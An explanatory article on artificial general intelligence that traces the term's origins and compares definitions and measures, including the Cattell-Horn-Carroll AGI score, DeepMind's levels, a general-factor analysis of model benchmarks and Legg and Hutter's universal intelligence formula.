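# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, whether it already exists, and how its persuasive power could be used

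## Where the term came from and what it contrasts with

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with human-level intelligence across a wide range of tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, performs well only on the kind of task its makers built it for, such as playing chess. "Human-level" might mean the level of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive, and "a wide range" might or might not include physical tasks such as changing a tyre. Two people can therefore agree on everything a machine does and still disagree on whether it is an AGI. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal, and since 2023 some researchers have claimed that it already exists.

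### Turing's substitute for a definition

The ambition is older than the term. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) took up the question "Can machines think?" He chose not to answer it by defining "machine" and "think", because if ordinary usage settled what those words mean, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game. In its first version, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which by putting typed questions to both. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Most later versions simply ask a judge to tell a person from a machine.

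Because the players in Turing's game type their answers, the judge can't see or hear them but can ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, so a program that can only play chess would lose. The game therefore tests for a broad range of abilities without anyone having to list them.

Turing saw that losing the imitation game would not prove that a machine can't think, since it might do something that deserves to be called thinking but do it very differently from a person. He called this objection a very strong one and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. A language model has since met that standard in a controlled trial. Turing also accepted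 that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it first.

### How the name arose

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* By the 1990s much of the field had turned from these broad early hopes to single tasks, and the best-known success was Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Ben Goertzel, who wanted to return to the older goal, recalls in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that colleagues considered anyone who talked about building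 real thinking machines a "nutcase".

Accounts conflict over who named that goal and when. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century, which is right for "artificial intelligence" but not for "artificial general intelligence". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, credits Goertzel with introducing it around 2007. The earliest use known to the people involved is from 1997, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud was writing about arms races and defined the term accordingly, as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples include running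 a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read more like a description of a mind, although Gubrud's definition was about whether machines could replace people in those operations.

Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* describes the separate origin of the phrase that spread through the field. In "2002 or so", he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, so he asked friends by email for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards.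 Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel remembers the book as coming out in 2005. Memory could easily account for the one-year difference over the email, and a 2007 publication would explain Todd's date. Whatever the exact dates, Gubrud used the term first, Legg came up with it independently, and Goertzel made it popular.

Goertzel also explains why he passed over "strong AI", the name that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred. Its opposite is "weak AI", which is an odd name for a system as good at chess as Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for the thesis, which he attacked, that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, whereas Goertzel wanted a term for what a machine can do.

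Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the new name appeared, told Scientific American that it served as "a pejorative", dividing researchers into those pursuing the real goal and those supposedly wasting their time on games, although the work on games later helped everybody. The psychologist Alison Gopnik objects to the idea itself. She holds that people don't have general intelligence either, because different problems call for different abilities and some of these work against each other; young children, for instance, learn flexibly but plan badly. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, but he writes that some can be more general than others, and the term requires only this weaker claim.

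The term's meaning then narrowed. Early definitions included physical work, and in a test often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry while computers got better at mathematics. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions therefore dropped physical tasks, and that AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A machine can therefore meet a recent definition and fail an older one.

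### Breadth, level, consciousness and autonomy

Musser distinguishes how many things a machine can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but can do almost nothing else. The first large language models, the predecessors of today's chatbots, would attempt nearly any typed request but did most of them badly. In Todd's examples, a bad chess program is narrow and weak, Deep Blue is narrow and strong, and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is perhaps general and weak. The argument about AGI concerns systems that are both general and strong.

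Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind formalized the distinction in their 2023 proposal for "Levels of AGI". They call a system's level its "performance", or depth, and its breadth "generality". They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Breadth therefore depends on the threshold, and we can't say whether a system is general without stating one. On a list of a thousand tasks, for example, a calculator would beat every human at a handful, and lowering the threshold would add no others. An early language model would pass most of the list if the threshold were "gives a relevant reply", but almost none of it if the threshold were "does as well as a skilled professional".

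This explains much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, mainly requires breadth and concludes that AGI came with language. Todd requires human-level ability and concludes that AGI has not arrived. Todd uses this standard because a machine with a narrower range than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that can do nearly everything a person does would act more like an addition to the workforce.

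Breadth also comes in degrees, so any line between narrow and general AI is a choice. Morris and colleagues sort systems only into "narrow" and "general", and Scientific American notes that they do not specify how many tasks separate the two. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that their scheme classes the Go program AlphaGo as "virtuoso narrow AI", the label for narrow systems at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject the two-way split and propose five levels of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

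Consciousness is separate from both breadth and level. A machine is conscious if there is something it is like to be that machine, and a complete record of the tasks it can do might not settle whether there is. Turing set the question aside, and Gubrud wrote that his systems did not have to be "conscious" or have any other competence that their work did not require. Burnell and colleagues likewise judge a system by what it accomplishes and stay neutral about how it does so. Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people nonetheless hear a claim of AGI as a claim about an inner life, or even a soul.

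Autonomy, the capacity to pursue a task without a person directing each step, causes more difficulty because some definitions include it and others do not. A thermostat can run unattended for years without being considered intelligent, while a system could answer every question superbly without ever starting anything on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Morris and colleagues at DeepMind grade autonomy on a separate scale and do not require it for generality or performance. OpenAI, by contrast, includes "highly autonomous" in its charter's definition. A system that answers superbly but never initiates anything could therefore be an AGI under the DeepMind researchers' definition but not under OpenAI's.

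### Superintelligence

Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. It has the same breadth as AGI but a higher level of ability. Todd reports a more precise definition from AI Futures, a forecasting group, which requires the gap between the machine and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. A machine could match ordinary professionals at every cognitive task and still fall well short of that.

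People confuse AGI with superintelligence partly because many expect one to follow quickly from the other. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and sees no reason for progress to stop there. Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, since a machine does not tire, has immediate access to fast calculation and stored facts, and can be copied without twenty years of schooling. One can accept this prediction and still keep the two terms distinct, but people often don't in popular usage. Under one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, AGI begins only when a machine outdoes the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills, which is close to what most researchers would call superintelligence.

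### Models, agents, benchmarks and harnesses

The systems now at issue are mostly large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a vast number of adjustable values rather than hand-written rules. Engineers first train them to predict the next word of a text, then train them further to answer, reason and act. Predicting how a chemistry textbook continues requires some knowledge of chemistry, and Agüera y Arcas thinks this is why training on word prediction produced models with such broad abilities.

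An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so it can carry out a task over many steps. For example, an agent can open an airline's site and try to book a flight, while a model without tools can only explain how to book one.

Researchers score and compare systems with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that Science News likens to student exams. A model whose training data included the questions can score well without the ability they are meant to test, which is why Burnell and colleagues want test items kept private. Even if the questions were new to the model, a high score may not predict how well it performs in practice. A person who passes the bar exam usually has other necessary skills that the exam does not test, and Mitchell warns against assuming the same of a machine with the same score.

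A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Its role makes it unclear whether to attribute intelligence to the model or to the whole system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner parts and because the whole system is what people use. They acknowledge that the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends on its harness. Some people who believe that AGI has arrived argue that the model already has the raw intelligence and lacks only the right software around it. Todd doubts that the model has this intelligence, and adds that even if it did, an AGI that still needs someone to build the rest of it does not yet exist.

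### Three families of definition

Most current definitions of AGI take one of three approaches. Some compare the machine with the human mind, ability by ability. Others are based on how well it learns in situations its makers did not prepare it for. The third group is based on paid work, such as OpenAI's definition, which requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". All three approaches have roots in the history above. Turing compared his machine with a person, and Gubrud asked whether it could run the factory. Goertzel and Pennachin's book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, required among other things that a system learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

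A machine might answer exam questions in any subject better than most graduates but retain nothing from one day to the next. Someone who compares its knowledge and reasoning with a graduate's might call it an AGI, someone who cares about learning would not, and an employer's answer would depend on the job. Real systems are similarly uneven, so whether they count as AGI also depends on the definition. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close with its model Astra, Musser observed that by some older definitions it had arrived years before, while by others essential faculties were still missing. The choice of definition also matters legally, because some government strategies and policies on AI now mention AGI. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of it is "simply impossible".

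## Definitions that compare machines with the human mind

The most common informal definition of an AGI is a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Applying this definition to a real system requires deciding which human to compare it with, which tasks to include, and how reliably the machine must do them.

The standard depends greatly on which people the machine is compared with, since no one person can do everything that all experts can do between them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a machine to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They reject the combined knowledge of all such adults as the standard because it would be superhuman. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of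 a high-school education.

"Almost all" is just as vague. A machine that succeeds at 95% of what we ask of it might fail one attempt in twenty at every task, or it might do everything perfectly except remember what happened yesterday, which it can never do. Even on a single task, success is a rate, because the same system can give very different results when it repeats the task, as Burnell and colleagues warn.

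### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, take their list of tasks from the psychology of intelligence testing. For more than a century, psychologists have given people large collections of mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who know many words also tend to know many facts, so a psychologist may treat both as signs of one broader ability.

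The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists, arranges the results in three layers. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits. These are grouped into broad abilities, such as working memory, and the top layer is a single general factor. Kevin McGrew, also one of the 33, merged the three psychologists' work into one scheme. His table has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), including smell, touch and bodily coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical abilities because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. Their ten domains are worth 10 points each, out of 100. The total is the AGI score, and 100% means AGI.

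| Domain (10 points each) | Examples of what a system must do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Earn the top mark in US Advanced Placement exams in at least two sciences | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Score 4 out of 6 on graduate-admission essays; find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve over 95% of grade-school word problems; do university calculus | 4 | 10 |
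| On-the-spot reasoning | Reach the 90th percentile of people on pattern puzzles | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film of up to three hours | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story or phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil for a minute; invent answers to under 5% of factual questions | 4 | 4 |
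| Visual processing | Rotate and fold shapes mentally; read clock faces | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; keep a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; compare two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning that a model is superhuman in some areas and below most people in others.

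### How the tests work

The framework lists tasks but has no official set of questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a model, judge by hand whether it can do them, and publish a total score. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a fixed dataset partly because AI companies sometimes train on material close to a known test, and they advise graders to rephrase questions to detect such training. The drawback is that two careful graders could arrive at different totals for the same model.

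The domain of on-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 10 points: 2 for deduction, 4 for working out hidden rules, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to change. To test the ability to work out hidden rules, Hendrycks and colleagues use private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles that require finding the figure that completes a pattern. They give the model the puzzles once as pictures and once described in words. On each version, the model earns nothing if it does worse than the median person, 1 point if it scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and 2 points if it scores at or above the 90th. GPT-5 earned 2 of these 4 points. It also did not earn the point for adapting to change, which depends on a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning.

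Many of the tests give no credit below a pass mark. A model that invents answers to 6% of factual questions gets 0 of the 4 points for accuracy, the same as a model that invents answers to 60%. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, a model must exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks, and GPT-5 got 0. A zero in the table can therefore mean that a model narrowly missed the pass mark or that it can't do the task at all.

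Very few university graduates would reach all of these pass marks, even though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the definition highly for specifying its reference class, the well-educated adult, so precisely. Only one person in ten reaches the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, the top Advanced Placement mark often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better of those who sit the exam, and full marks in geometry require solving competition problems. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, rather than someone with a degree. They report scores for two models but no people, so we don't know what a typical well-educated adult would score. GPT-5's score of 57% is 43 points short of full marks, but the gap between GPT-5 and an ordinary graduate could be much smaller.

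*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds another gap in the definition, which does not state whether an AGI must start tasks on its own or need only perform them when prompted.

No one seems to have published an AGI score for a model released in 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which models mathematically how human and machine abilities change together, still uses the scores from October 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote then that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. We can't infer from their forecast or the 57% score how OpenAI's Astra would do, and 57% should not be taken as the score of the best current systems.

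### What a single number hides

GPT-5's total is a plain sum:

$$9+10+10+7+4+0+4+4+6+3=57$$

Since every domain is worth 10 points, this is the same as turning each domain score into a percentage and taking the ordinary average. In an ordinary average, a strength in one place makes up for a weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rejects this and proposes a family of averages instead:

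$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $x_i$ is the percentage score in domain $i$, and $p$ controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses. With $p=1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With $p=-1$, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As $p$ goes to negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

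For GPT-5 the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt[10]{90\times100\times100\times70\times40\times0\times40\times40\times60\times30}=0$$

because multiplying by the zero for memory storage wipes out everything else. This captures the idea that a mind unable to retain anything new has a defect that no amount of algebra can repair.

The geometric mean is a poor measure of progress, though. GPT-4 scores zero in four domains, so its geometric mean is 0, the same as GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 improved in seven domains. The result also depends heavily on rounding. Hendrycks and colleagues describe memory storage in current models as "near 0%", and their scoring awards whole points. If GPT-5 had earned 1% of the available marks for storage instead of none, its geometric mean would be about 39. At 10%, it would be about 49, while the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 58. *A Coherence-Based Measure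 of AGI* acknowledges that the harsher averages can fall towards zero on uneven profiles, and recommends plotting the score over a range of values of $p$ and summarising the whole curve.

A similar objection applies to the equal weights, because nothing in psychology shows that auditory processing matters exactly as much as reasoning. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other mental tests, which might justify giving it more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this correlation may not hold for machines. They weight the domains equally because they don't know which matter most.

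GPT-5's score depends on how the domains are weighted. If we raise memory storage to 20% of the total and shrink the other domains equally, the score falls to 51. If we leave memory storage out, it rises to 63. If we give half of all the weight to knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where GPT-5 does best, it rises to 68. Reasonable people could therefore score GPT-5 anywhere from about 50 to 70, but not at 100, because a weighted average reaches 100 only when every domain that carries any weight does. The same is true of the geometric and harmonic means. The choice of average and weights therefore affects how far a machine appears to be from AGI, but not whether it meets this definition.

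Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the total "could be misleading" and give the example of a system that scores zero for memory storage and perfectly on everything else. Its total would be 90%, but it would have a kind of amnesia. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, an analogy that fits the lowest score better than the sum they chose. They advise publishing the whole profile of scores with the total.

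Averages can also hide unevenness within a domain. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails trivially easy ones. We could rely only on the first for everyday work. They propose dropping the idea of a hidden quantity called intelligence and measuring how success changes with difficulty. Under their formula, a system is more general when its successes are less spread out along the scale of difficulty.

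Oddly, the formula rates a machine that solves every easy task and nothing else as more general than one that solves every easy task and every hard one, because the first has a narrower spread. The measure therefore only makes sense alongside a separate measure of how difficult the tasks a system can handle are. Someone also still has to choose the range of tasks, which was one of the gaps in the informal definition.

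### Workarounds that hide weaknesses

People use GPT-5 for long projects even though it scores zero on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to compensate for a weakness in another.

Their main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Because a model can't learn a company's software once and remember it, a programmer has to put the entire codebase into the context window every time, using working memory in place of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive, overloads the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's internal numerical values as it learns.

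Models also make up facts, and developers often deal with this by letting the model search a database or the web before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues think the search hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no record of its own experiences. Finding a document can help with the first weakness, but it isn't the same as learning from last week's conversations with a particular user.

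Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, takes nearly the opposite view of tools. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. He argues that writing, mathematical notation and libraries all extended what people could think, and that we do not call them illusions of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues are closer to Krakauer. They favour testing whole systems and would give the people in the comparison group the same tools. But they acknowledge that if a system can look up a historical event during a memory test, the test measures its ability to search.

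A system's score for memory storage depends largely on the rules of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues require a new session, separate from the one in which the model first saw the material, and they switch off external tools. Their example of such a tool is internet search, so it is unclear whether a file of notes that the harness keeps for the model would count. A grader who allowed the notes might award several points where a stricter one would award none. Whether a system without a memory of its own can be generally intelligent at all is a philosophical question with its own literature. The practical claim that workarounds fail on long tasks is easier to settle, because researchers can give a system with good notes a job that lasts several weeks and see how it does.

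### DeepMind's levels and their 2026 successor

In their 2023 "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues classify systems on a grid rather than giving them a score out of 100. The grid has two columns, narrow and general, and six rows for performance. Level 0 is "No AI", and Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2 to 4, "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso", require at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Level 5, "Superhuman", means better than everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, which lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as narrow virtuosos and marks the general virtuoso level "not yet achieved".

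They use "skilled adults" to mean people who have the skill in question, so they would compare a machine's English writing only with that of people fluent and literate in English. For any skill that takes training, this is a tougher standard than comparison with the general population.

In 2023, "Levels of AGI" classed ChatGPT and similar chatbots as "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, but not at most. Krakauer's summary of the paper classes them as "Competent" narrow AI instead, which confuses their level on a few tasks with their overall rating. The paper's rating covers only the chatbots of 2023. Some readers may count "Emerging AGI" as AGI because the label includes the word, while others require "Competent AGI" or higher.

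In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, published a follow-up that replaces the single "general" column with ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

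Their list overlaps with the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it drops mathematics and reading as separate domains and adds learning, metacognition and attention. They propose reporting processing speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

The bigger change is in how machines are compared with people. Hendrycks and colleagues set many of their pass marks on existing AI benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues propose giving machines and a large sample of adults the same new, private tasks under the same conditions, and reporting what percentage of the people the machine beats on each faculty. They keep the ten results separate rather than adding them together, and describe three possible profiles: a system that falls below the median person on at least one faculty, one that beats the median on all ten, and one that reaches the 99th percentile on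 all ten. They do not name any of these as the point where AGI begins.

If the ten faculties were independent of one another, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them. They are not independent, so the real share would be much larger, but most people would still fail. Making this the standard for AGI therefore means requiring more than a typical human can do. A standard based on a typical human would have to allow some weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues lean towards the stricter view, holding that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence".

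The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, because good tests do not exist for many of the abilities it lists, particularly metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Its framework has therefore not yet led to any conclusions about actual machines.

### Do machines have a general factor?

All of these schemes break intelligence into parts, but in people the parts are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on the others, and he proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain this. Researchers now measure the pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people, typically 40 to 60%.

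Psychologists agree on the statistic but not on what it means. Some take *g* to be a real feature of the brain, such as its processing speed. Others, following Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson, think the correlations arise because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities, so *g* summarises a person's performance without causing it.

Krakauer applied the same method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. He collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the cells in the resulting table were filled, because old models were never run on the new benchmarks and developers no longer run new models on the old ones. Among the eight benchmarks with enough models in common, all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect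 correlation.

For his main analysis, he used the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. By this measure, the general factor is stronger in models than in people.

There are good reasons to treat the 90% figure with caution. Psychologists sample people from a population, but engineers build each model to beat the previous one, so scores on nearly all benchmarks rise together over time. When Krakauer subtracted a steady upward trend from each benchmark, the figure fell to 77%. An earlier analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66%. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies work to raise their scores on the best-known benchmarks. All five benchmarks are written exams, whereas human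 intelligence tests cover far more varied abilities, such as remembering pictures or copying patterns with blocks. We would expect scores on a narrower set of tests to agree more closely.

The evidence for the "fall" in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence that the general factor exists. The factor explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer thinks the share fell because companies had all been building larger models with more data, and then began to specialise in reasoning, programming or the use of tools. On four benchmarks, the figure dropped as low as 64% for models released from September 2024, but that group contained only four models, too few for any statistical test.

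Krakauer did test the other results, by shuffling the scores at random 10,000 times and checking how often chance produced a factor as strong. One general factor passed in all seven analyses, and a second factor passed in none. These tests confirm that a general factor existed in each period, but not that it weakened. With seven models on each side of the comparison, a few unusual ones could account for the difference. Ceiling effects could also contribute, because once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, little variation is left for the other scores to correlate with.

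Krakauer also argues that specialised abilities compete with each other beneath the general factor. After removing that factor, he found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24, and he reads this as evidence that models get better at one thing at the expense of another. But removing a general factor produces negative correlations whether or not there are trade-offs, because a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. With five tests that contribute about equally, this effect alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, almost exactly what he found. The exceptions are more informative, because competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests two clusters of related abilities.

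Even a very strong general factor would not show that any model is an AGI. The factor describes how scores vary across a group of models, and it could appear in a group of weak models as easily as in a group of very capable ones. It also does not reflect weaknesses that all the models share. If every model scores zero on storing new memories, scores on that test do not vary, so Krakauer's framework would not detect the weakness that lowers GPT-5's score the most in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues.

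The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups abilities by how scores vary among people, and the abilities of machines might group quite differently. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates several claims that people tend to conflate when they apply the theory to AI: that certain scores go together, that they reflect an underlying ability, and that this ability predicts how the system will do at something else. Each claim needs its own evidence from machines, however well it holds for people. The ten domains can still serve as a checklist of what a well-educated adult can do, but researchers have to find out for each kind of system whether a high score in one domain predicts anything beyond the tasks on the test.

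## Definitions that measure learning in unfamiliar situations

A checklist of abilities measures what a system can already do, regardless of how it gained those abilities. Other researchers define intelligence as the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this idea into a formula. In its example, if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it. Legg also suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel.

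### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent the goal, so it has to work it out from the rewards, much as a dog does in training.

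An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with a weight for each:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
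- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which would seem an odd bet. They want agents that bet on the simplest explanation to do better on average, so the measure must give simpler environments more weight.

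Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9:

$$\Upsilon(A)=\tfrac{1}{4}(0.9)+\tfrac{1}{32}(0.1)\approx 0.228$$

$$\Upsilon(B)=\tfrac{1}{4}(0.5)+\tfrac{1}{32}(0.9)\approx 0.153$$

B has the higher unweighted average, 0.7 against 0.5, but A scores higher overall because the simple environment counts eight times as much as the complex one. Even a perfect result in the complex environment would add only 0.031. Deep Blue does badly for the same reason. Chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the simple ones. Legg and Hutter rate it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

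Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for the job, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever and there is no general method for identifying them. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition rather than a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach the value but never reach it. They concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed another related practical test, which generates interactive environments automatically and adapts to agents of different speeds and abilities.

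The weights also depend on the programming language in which we measure length. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator program, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But a few bits can reverse a ranking. If another language gave our first environment a complexity of 5 and the second 2, A would score about 0.053 and B about 0.241. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting the environments this way.

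The formula includes no comparison with people, so it can rank agents without determining which of them is an AGI. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score. They suspect that the human brain is quite specialised for information from human senses, and that some learning programs might score almost as well.

### Skill that training can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because with enough training data or hand-written rules, developers can make a system as good as they like at Go or chess without making it any better at learning something else. If one program reaches a certain standard of chess after a hundred games and another reaches the same standard after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defined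 intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had.

Under universal intelligence, an agent earns full credit for answers that were built in from the start, whereas Chollet would discount them. Legg and Hutter's formula does still favour fast learners, since an agent collects less reward while it is working out what to do.

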